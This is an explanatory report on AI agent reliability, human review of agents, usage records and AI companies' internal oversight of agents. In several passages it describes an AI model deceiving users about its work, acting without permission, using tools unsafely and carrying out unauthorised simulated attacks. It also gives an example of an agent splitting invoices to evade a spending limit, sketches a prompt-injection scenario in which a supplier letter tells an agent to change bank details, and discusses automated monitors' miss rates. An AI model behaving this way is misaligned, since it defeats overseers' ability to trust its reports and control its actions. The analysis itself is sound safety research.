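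Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination, which matters more for delegation, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. An agent that reports 90% confidence on each of 10,000 invoices and gets 9,000 right is perfectly calibrated, but a clerk can't use its confidence to find the 1,000 mistakes. An agent with good discrimination would report lower confidence on most of the invoices it gets wrong, so the clerk could check the low-confidence invoices and release the others.

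Agents improved most clearly at following rules. On τ-bench, the researchers checked whether agents made unauthorised changes, charged or refunded wrong amounts, skipped identity checks, or let customers talk them out of following the airline's policy. Recent models broke these rules much less often than older ones, and each developer's most capable models complied best. Serious violations were rare. Charging or refunding the wrong amount remained the most common violation in every model, which is a concern for anyone hoping to let agents handle payments.

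Rabanser and colleagues think developers may have deliberately trained agents for calibration and safety, but not yet for consistency and discrimination. They can't confirm this because developers keep their training methods secret. If this is right, the two lagging metrics could improve quickly once developers train for them.

### Whether reliability is therefore the limit

These results give a company good reason to hesitate before letting an agent act alone, and many people who build agents say reliability is their main problem. But the study does not go as far as showing that agents are too unreliable for consequential decisions.

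The Princeton study covers two benchmarks, and neither involves paying suppliers, approving loans or treating patients. It also tests each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its steps. Scaffolds can make a large difference, as Microsoft's medical study shows. MAI-DxO's panel of agents raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash on the hard cases from 46.4% to nearly 69%, UA.News reports. It added only about four percentage points to GPT-5, which reached 78.9% on its own. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also one of the 15 models in the Princeton study. A better scaffold might have made some of that study's agents more reliable, particularly the weaker ones.

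Measurement errors can make agents look worse, too. When an answer key is wrong, an agent that confidently gives the right answer appears overconfident. Nearly all agents did better on accuracy, predictability and safety on the 26 verified τ-bench tasks than on the full 50. Consistency did not reliably improve, so faulty answer keys don't explain the inconsistency. Agents may be less consistent in normal use than in these tests, which set the randomness to zero. The safety results depend on a language model's judgments, which are sometimes wrong.

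The newest models in the study are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and developers have released stronger ones since. There is little evidence of how those successors perform over repeated attempts. Playtech.ro's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* reports a small test by the technology site VentureBeat, which planted five bugs in a real program and gave each of four models three attempts at each bug. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 10 of its 15 attempts and Opus 5.5 in nine. All four models fixed the simplest bug every time and none fixed the hardest. Fable succeeded in seven of its nine attempts at the other three bugs, so it fixed at least one of them on some attempts but not others.

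Five bugs are far too few to estimate a rate, and a cap on the number of steps may have caused some of the failures, since Opus passed ten attempts when VentureBeat raised the cap. In TasteVal, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs were still improving their solutions after 30 of the 40 hours, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. This suggests that newer models are steadier over long tasks, but neither source shows that inconsistency has gone away.

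The benchmarks are also too small to certify an agent for decisions with very high stakes, though they can expose an unreliable one. Five runs of 26 tasks make 130 attempts. By the rule of thumb from the previous section, even a perfect record would show only that the error rate is below about 2.3%, and repeated runs of the same task are weaker evidence than new tasks. For GAIA's 825 attempts, the figure is about 0.4%. But review of a million-dollar payment stops being worthwhile only when the agent errs less than once in 30,000 payments, or about 0.003% of the time. A company may therefore keep its reviewers because nobody has measured the agent's error rate precisely enough, which is as much a gap in oversight as a fault in the agent.

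The study also leaves out deliberate attacks. Its scope includes a supplier's invoice with an unusual date format, but not a forged letter asking for new bank details. Resistance to fraud may matter more than any of the twelve metrics for the payments a company most fears getting wrong.

### Whether enough capability would bring reliability

Some people would say that reliability needs no separate attention because a sufficiently capable agent will be reliable. An agent that is always right is also consistent, and it can correctly report complete confidence every time.

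Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds for perfect accuracy but think it has little practical use. The models they tested were far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. When accuracy is less than perfect, two equally accurate agents can differ greatly in reliability, as the two invoice agents do. An agent can also score well on a benchmark but do poorly when the tasks are reworded.

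Their reply is convincing for general-purpose agents on hard tasks, but weaker for routine work. The average consistency score can never fall below (2p − 1)², where p is now the agent's accuracy, meaning its average success rate over all tasks. An agent with 90% accuracy must score at least 0.64, one with 99% at least 0.96, and one with 99.9% at least 0.996. Accuracy close to 100% therefore guarantees high consistency. Benchmarks get harder every year, but routine work such as processing a company's invoices mostly doesn't, so better models could eventually do it accurately enough to leave little room for inconsistency.

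The remaining errors could still be very expensive. An agent that is right 99.9% of the time makes ten mistakes in 10,000 payments, and its accuracy is the same whether those are ten duplicate bills for paper or ten large transfers to thieves. Discrimination and the severity of errors would still matter at that level, long after consistency had stopped being a problem.

How reliable an agent needs to be also depends on its authority. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because a programmer reviews their suggestions. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts without review. Poor reliability therefore better explains why people hesitate to remove the human than why they hesitate to use agents at all.

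### Alignment as a separate reason to hold back

An agent can be capable and consistent and still exceed its authority. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was better than its predecessors at completing challenging tasks without human help. But it was also more deceptive than the model before it, and did not always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

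Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and preventing "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy. A persistent agent succeeds more often, but it can also exceed its limits. On a test that counts only cleared invoices, an agent that splits a large invoice to get round its spending limit would score higher than one that stays within it.

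Deception also weakens the other protections. A reviewer who relies on the agent's account of its work will catch fewer errors if that account is false. The Princeton study's predictability metrics have the same weakness because they use the agent's reported confidence.

Evidence from late 2026 is mixed, even for a single model, on whether alignment is improving along with capability, as the gains in rule-following on τ-bench might suggest. Jaffe and Sherburn looked for forbidden shortcuts in TasteVal and found none in the final submissions of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. They attribute their low rates partly to instructions and an environment designed to discourage cheating. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the same model more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised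 attacks on software supply chains in simulations. An agent that behaves well with few opportunities to misbehave may not do so with many, which is why an agent's reach matters so much in the theory of delegation.

OpenAI had a more capable model, GPT-6.1 Astra, ready to sell but chose not to release it because of concerns about its alignment. This was a developer's decision about a product, not a customer's decision about which tasks to hand over. Jain told reporters that OpenAI sets an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users, according to LBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of latest model amid safety concerns*. Mint reported that the company would instead work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable.

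## What studies show about human reviewers

When a company worries about an agent's mistakes or its aims, it usually has a person approve the agent's decisions. How much this helps depends on the share of errors the person catches (d in the cost model). Researchers have measured that share in several settings and often found it to be below half.

### What a reviewer needs

A clerk who reviews an AI agent's payments needs attention, information, competence, time and the authority to refuse. If any of these is missing, the clerk may approve a fraudulent payment as readily as a legitimate one.

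When people face too many approval requests, they stop looking at them closely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect habit rather than trust in the agent.

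Reviewers also can't judge an action if they don't see it or its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and traced 105 partly to problems with user review. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, some of which were also among the 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The clerk would have the same problem if the screen showed "update supplier record" but not that the bank account would change.

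As for authority, Dan Leiva, a consultant who advises executives on AI, argues in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* that nobody will stop a decision if they are penalized for doing so. This is his opinion, but it is plausible for a clerk whose manager tracks how many invoices they process per hour.

The machine's answer can sway even a reviewer with all of these advantages. Besides automation bias, Mitchell and colleagues point to anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with an answer if they see it before forming their own.

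### Professionals who receive wrong advice

Much of the evidence on automation bias comes from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82% to 46%.

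More experience gave readers better protection against false AI findings in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study with nine readers. When the AI marked aneurysms that weren't there, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without the AI. The study is too small to show that experts in general are immune to this kind of error.

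Reviewers can recognize the right answer and still make the wrong decision. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation study, found that trainee doctors who had classified a breast image correctly still followed a wrong AI estimate and changed their recommendation for the patient in 19.4% of cases. An approval step therefore needs reviewers who will act on their doubts as well as notice problems.

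Doctors may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in actual practice, compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who didn't. It found no detectable sign that the doctors had simply adopted the chatbot's assessments, but this doesn't show how many of the chatbot's errors they would have caught.

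### Whether a person improves on the AI alone

AI advice can help people on balance even if it sometimes misleads them. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of people reading X-rays, AI feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 4.8 when it was wrong. But a company deciding whether to delegate needs to know whether a person improves on the AI.

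*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before AI agents came into wide use, so the technology they tested is now out of date. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations.

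When people were better at the task than the AI, combining the two produced results 0.46 standard deviations better than either alone. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues cite a set of experiments with the same design in which pairing people with an AI beat the AI alone on one task and did worse than it on another. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. They also found that showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

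This weakens the case for human review as agents improve. A doctor who is less accurate than MAI-DxO but can overrule it might well make the final diagnoses less accurate. However, the experiments mostly measured average performance, which can hide rare disasters, and a reviewer who slightly lowers the average may still be worth having if she prevents the worst errors. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned parts of the task in advance to the person or the AI, depending on which was better at them.

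### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A company can measure d by planting proposals with known flaws among the real ones and counting how many of them the reviewer rejects. Airports already test baggage screeners this way. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes systems that add pre-recorded images of bombs, guns and knives to the X-rays of passengers' bags. Real threats are rare, so the fictional ones give screeners practice and show which screeners miss too many. Many countries require such systems.

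Suppose a company plants 40 flawed invoices over a few months and the clerk rejects 26. The share of errors the clerk catches is then d = 26/40 = 0.65. If the agent gets 2% of invoices wrong, 0.02 × 0.35 = 0.7% of invoices, or about one in 143, will have an uncaught error. If each error costs $10,000, the review prevents an average of 0.02 × 0.65 × $10,000 = $130 of losses per invoice.

Forty cases give only a rough estimate of d. The 95% interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.78, so the true rate of uncaught errors could be from one invoice in 100 to one in 225. The overall d can also hide poor detection of one kind of error. If 20 of the planted invoices were duplicate bills and 20 were forged requests to change bank details, the clerk might have caught every duplicate but only six forgeries, which would make d 0.3 for forgeries. The company should therefore score each kind of error separately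 and plant enough of the kinds it fears most.

False alarms matter too, because a clerk who refuses every invoice catches all the bad ones but also blocks the good ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They did better on larger errors, catching 29% of ratings that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four.

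Suppose the invoice clerk, who catches 65% of errors (d = 0.65), also rejects 10% of correct invoices. If 200 of 10,000 invoices were wrong, the clerk would reject 130 of those and 980 correct ones. Almost nine in ten rejections would be mistaken, and a manager who sees that record may start to overrule the clerk.

The test works only if the planted cases look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that projected threats sometimes look artificial, which could make them less effective. If a clerk rejects a planted invoice with an obviously fake letterhead, that shows only that the clerk can recognise a test. The company also has to make sure that the bank never pays a planted invoice, even if the clerk approves it.

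### People supervising agents

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest planted-error test of people supervising an agent. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If reviewers caught 5% of errors in the earlier invoice example, reviewing the 2% agent's work would prevent $10 of losses per invoice, half the cost of the review.

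The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic was also testing a product, an automated check called auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The company then made auto mode the default for many customers, in place of individual approvals.

People did better when the prompts described actions in plain language. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked these seven 59.6% of the time. They mostly objected to the more intrusive ones. Of 34 people, 30 let the agent phone the airport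 to confirm a flight, but only 12 let it read private messages.

Yan also let some participants set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about four kinds of action, such as spending money. These participants blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They felt no less in control than the other participants did. Some of the approvals may reflect what people wanted, since a user may be glad of an unrequested call to the airport. But rules that send most decisions back to a person still depend on that person's judgement.

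Programmers missed most defects that gave no warning sign. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed tasks with a coding agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. The code passed the automatic checks, which the programmers had been told covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, which suggests that they would miss more under time pressure.

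A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Programmers fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task in which the checks had failed, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but if the pattern holds, reviewers of a more reliable agent will see fewer failures that remind them to be careful.

Experienced developers take shortcuts that would miss such defects. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Most of the developers rarely watched an agent while it was running. Afterwards, many treated its plan as a faithful record of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, or skimmed its output. Some simply trusted the agent when the work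 was unfamiliar to them. One developer had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier.

The developers were careful about some things. One read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system. Many did their most useful oversight before the agent started, by configuring it to avoid known mistakes and splitting its work into pieces small enough to test. Such preparation depends less on anyone staying alert.

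### Whether overseeing wears people down

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. The more work a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and conclude that overseeing an agent erodes the skills that oversight requires. Their position paper also describes a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents will learn to produce work that is easy to approve rather than correct.

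The argument is plausible, but much of its support comes from self-reports and from studies of other kinds of automation. Dissanayake and colleagues found that frequent users of agents caught about as many defects as occasional users. This shows no sign of either lost skill or adaptation, though a study of 36 people at one point in time can't rule out lost skill. Critics might hope that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to use search engines sensibly. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks for authority to act while its plan is still unfolding.

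The paper proposes many remedies. Reviewers could record their own decision before seeing the agent's, which would prevent anchoring, and see related actions together. Software could check whatever needs no judgement. Employers could schedule breaks, have reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI, and make sure nobody approves work they benefit from. They could also plant errors and use the ones reviewers miss to decide when a reviewer needs rest or retraining. Such monitoring is workplace surveillance, as the paper acknowledges, and people may dislike tools that make them think harder.

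Training alone may not help reviewers catch many more errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an older trial in which 522 scientific peer reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine major errors, and short training courses improved their performance only modestly. These reviewers were checking work by people, so the problem of missed errors is not limited to reviewing AI work.

### When a human reviewer makes a bad system acceptable

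Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that weak human review can be worse than none. He examined 41 policies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by a machine, which an agency can satisfy by adding a person who approves everything. Others let officials overrule the algorithm, and a third group requires "meaningful" oversight by people who understand the algorithm and don't rely on it too much.

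Green found little evidence that people can do what these policies expect. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several parts of the United States, by contrast, often overruled advice to release defendants, which led to more detention. The evidence predates today's agents and is mixed. Green cites one evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, corrected many of an algorithm's errors.

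His second objection is that these policies legitimise flawed systems. The promise of a human check reassures the public, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on the official who approved the decision rather than on the managers who chose the system. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. Green argues that this discretion could not fix the errors and biases that had worried the court.

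He would require an agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead. If officials would need to overrule an algorithm often, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

Green argues that an approval step can lead an organisation to delegate more because it makes everyone feel safer, even if the reviewer catches almost nothing. This makes it harder to tell whether capability or oversight is the binding limit on delegation.

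### When review works

The case for human review is strongest when the review is selective, well informed and tested. Anthropic reports that users of its coding tool approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. People evidently engage more with a few substantial questions than with hundreds of small ones, although some of those rejections are surely matters of taste.

Skill and feedback help as well. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed 57% of hidden defects and beginners 17%. Participants overall fixed 28% in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first results. Some of that gain may come from practice with the tasks, but telling reviewers what they missed seems worth trying.

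People can also contribute knowledge that an agent lacks. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several studies in which agents that operate a computer did better when a person could steer them than when they worked alone. In three experiments described in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person working with a team of agents caught between 8% and 18% of the errors that the team corrected. The agents often found problems in code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. Even a small share of catches can be valuable if those errors would otherwise have been missed.

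Automated checks can take over some of the work, as auto mode does, but adding more may help less than expected if they make the same errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges that made so many of the same errors that their votes were equivalent to about two independent ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, but its test of 1,053 people does not show how well they would do this.

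Companies therefore have no ready-made way to add effective oversight. If reviewers catch 14% of dangerous actions, improving the human capability to spot them is an unsolved problem. This also makes it harder to test whether the agent or the oversight is the binding limit. A company that hires more reviewers and still can't delegate safely may conclude that the agent is the obstacle, when the new reviewers are missing the same errors as the old ones.

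## What usage records show about delegated work

Usage records come from people doing their own work, with their own files and money, whereas people in an experiment know they are being studied and usually have little to lose. But because nobody controlled the conditions, usage records are better evidence of how much people delegate than of why.

Anthropic used two sets of records in its February 2026 study of agent autonomy. The first was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. A tool call is a single action, such as reading a file or sending an email. The sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic couldn't reliably link the calls into sessions, so it couldn't follow a whole task. The second set came from Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic could follow whole sessions there, but nearly all of them involved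 software. Privacy rules kept staff from reading the records, so Claude classified them.

### How much of the work is consequential

Claude judged that 80% of the tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a human approval step. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Seemingly irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, made up only 0.8% of the total.

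Claude also rated the actions for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. Few kinds of action scored high on both. We would expect this pattern if companies keep agents away from dangerous work, whatever their reason.

These figures could be wrong in either direction. Anthropic checked Claude's classifications and found that Claude sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none, so the true share may be below 73%. But a customer's staff may check an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see them. Some of the riskiest actions were probably security tests, and Anthropic doesn't know whether any of the cryptocurrency trades were real.

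Counting actions also makes consequential decisions look rarer than they are. An invoice agent might make 30 calls to read and compare documents before the one that pays the invoice. If only the payment is irreversible, about 3% of the agent's actions are irreversible, even though all of its decisions are. The 0.8% figure therefore doesn't measure the share of delegated decisions that are hard to undo.

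People were less involved in complex work. Claude identified some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. If the first explanation is right, some people delegate because supervising is too much work, so their delegation is weak evidence that they trust the agent.

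### How supervision changes with experience

In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

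Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents but do it differently. They watch for trouble instead of approving each action, which is a move from the second step of delegation to the third. The company therefore advises regulators against requiring a person to approve every action, and would rather they ask whether people can step in when it matters.

Other explanations also fit the data. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the rise may come from people finding the setting that turns the prompts off. People who disliked the tool probably left before their 750th session, so the average could rise even if nobody changed their habits. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Some users may be tired of approving prompts, and someone who approves nearly everything loses little by switching them off.

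People interrupt Claude only partly for safety reasons. In a sample of 500,000, 32% of interruptions were to correct Claude or give it missing technical context, and 17% were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some people interrupted because they already had all the help they needed. Claude also stopped on its own, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops), while 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation. Anthropic accepts that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

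Later in 2026, Anthropic replaced individual approvals with an automated check for many customers, so a high rate of unapproved actions is now weaker evidence of what users chose. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that an automated check is better than constant prompts, but notes that Anthropic's check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the company's test. He worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. For example, a supplier's letter could include a line telling the invoice agent to change the bank details.

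### The argument for a deployment overhang

Anthropic's case that models can handle more autonomy than people give them has five steps:

1. If capability alone determined how long agents work without stopping, the longest turns would become suddenly longer with each new model.
2. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns grew smoothly, from under 25 minutes to over 45.
3. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate.
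4. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the staff went from intervening 5.4 times per session to 3.3 times.
5. Existing models can therefore handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice.

The "longest turns" here are at the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. Many short turns probably reflect short requests, such as renaming a file, rather than reluctance to give the agent autonomy.

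Turn length is also a weak measure of autonomy. A faster model finishes the same work sooner, so its turns get shorter even if users trust it just as much. The longest turns became somewhat shorter again after mid-January 2026, and Anthropic suggests two possible causes. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people may have moved from ambitious hobby projects back to narrower work tasks after the holidays. If such changes can shorten the longest turns, they may also have helped lengthen them earlier.

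Capability could still be the cause of smooth growth, because people take time to find out what a new model can do. If they try slightly longer tasks each week and keep going when those succeed, better models will produce a smooth rise. The lack of sudden jumps shows only that improved capability doesn't immediately lead to longer turns.

The comparison with METR's estimate is weaker still. A company is unlikely to let an agent pay invoices if half the payments go wrong, so a fair comparison would use the length of tasks the agent can complete as reliably as its users need. The two figures also measure different things, since METR's five hours is how long a person would take to do a task that an agent might finish in 40 minutes. Anthropic itself says the figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's tests involve no people and no real consequences.

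Anthropic's staff would also have intervened less if the agent had improved and needed less help. The drop in interventions would then be evidence that capability had limited delegation until the agent improved, not that the agent could have handled more all along.

Even if these objections hold, people with access to the same product give it very different amounts of freedom, so some of them could probably delegate more software work without a better model. To find out how much more, Anthropic, or preferably someone who doesn't sell the models, could take tasks that users now approve step by step, run them without approval in a copy of the same environment, and count the additional errors.

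Outside software engineering, no field accounted for more than a few percent of the tool calls in the study. In programming, people can test the code and restore the old version if it fails, so even a large overhang there would be weak evidence about paying suppliers or treating patients.

### Who decides what within a session

A follow-up, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), measured delegation more directly, by who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions run by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

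People who knew more about a task got more work out of each instruction. Claude took about five actions per prompt from a novice and about twelve per prompt from an expert. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, not of programming. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she can tell Claude exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts must follow, and notices the case it gets wrong at the end of the month.

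Novices' sessions also succeeded less often. Anthropic counted a success as verified if there was hard evidence for it, such as passing tests. By that standard, 15% of novices' sessions succeeded, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions by people with intermediate or higher expertise. The gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions from the same month that involved the same kind of work and had similar value.

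This suggests that delegation is limited partly by how well people can say precisely what they want and recognise when they haven't got it. A better model might compensate for some of this, but so might user training or a clearer way to specify the task. However, the classifier judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session going badly could make a competent person look like a novice. More actions per prompt also don't always mean the agent has more authority, because a precise instruction can lead to a lot of work while leaving the agent little to decide.

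Over the seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent deploying, configuring and running software grew from 14% to 21%. Mistakes made when running software can affect customers directly, so this is a small step towards more consequential work. The study left out sessions without a person taking part, which Anthropic says make up a substantial share of activity. These are also the sessions in which people delegate the most.

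### AI companies as users of their own agents

The companies that develop AI agents have the newest models and know their weaknesses better than any customer. If these companies still leave a decision to people, it is probably not because they are unfamiliar with the technology.

In their November 2026 report on these companies, Pistillo and colleagues divide the handover of AI research and development to agents into three parts.

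| Part of the work | What agents take over | Progress by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Writing research code, preparing training data | Claude wrote over 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. OpenAI's research staff used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday |
| Review | Checking other agents' work and watching for harmful behaviour | AI monitors check most activity and pass a tiny share of it to people |
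| Decision-making | Setting research directions, authorising training runs and releases | People still set the overall direction and make the go/no-go decisions |

Much as in Claude Code sessions, agents carry out most of the work, while people make most of the decisions about what to do and whether the result is good enough.

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, where Claude "led" 26% of AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either led the task or, under close direction, did large parts of it. Claude wasn't working fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

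The rise to 26% doesn't show that companies are increasingly handing over important decisions, including safety assessments and decisions to deploy a model, though Pistillo and colleagues take it as a sign that they are. An agent that leads a supervised task has no authority to release anything, and in the more detailed part of their report, decision-making is the least delegated of the three.

Pistillo and colleagues have better grounds for a forecast. In one Anthropic project on AI safety, agents designed all the experiments. GRC Report's *Anthropic's Latest Findings Point to a Growing Governance Challenge Inside AI Development* notes that people still defined the problem and decided how to score the results. Pistillo and colleagues also cite companies that expect agents to run the whole process by 2027 or 2028. Anthropic has told investors that it may require human approval for certain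 decisions, but hasn't said which.

People may keep these decisions partly because agents can't yet make them well. In 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. METR's best guess, according to Globaia's summary of the assessment, is that AI caused about 80% of that acceleration, mainly by helping researchers. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3-fold or threefold.

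Outsiders have little other evidence. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence, arguing that publishing it would show competitors how to speed up. When a company assesses itself, the evidence can be weaker than it looks. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with problems in its sample size and framing.

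OpenAI's progress is hard to compare with Anthropic's. OpenAI publishes how often its agents succeed at each kind of research task but, as Pistillo and colleagues note, not how independently the agents work, so it has no figure comparable to Anthropic's 26%. It does report 5.7 agent workdays per human workday, but that measures the amount of work, not who is in charge of it.

### How little people review

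The claim that people review less than 0.01% of internal agent activity is based on a few published numbers. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies that its agents produce between 50 and 100 million a week. People review about 50 of these, or at most 0.0001%. For OpenAI, Pistillo and colleagues derive a share between 0.001% and 0.01%.

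These shares cover only dedicated safety review, so they exclude ordinary checks such as an engineer reading an agent's code before adding it to a product. They show that people rarely look for signs of sabotage or other misbehaviour themselves, but not that 99.99% of the work gets no human attention.

Automated checks do most of the monitoring of agents' work. According to Mint, a monitor examines every action on Anthropic's most-used internal platform before the agent carries it out. In August it analysed more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in the month. Nobody outside the company can tell how many harmful actions the monitor missed or how many harmless ones it blocked.

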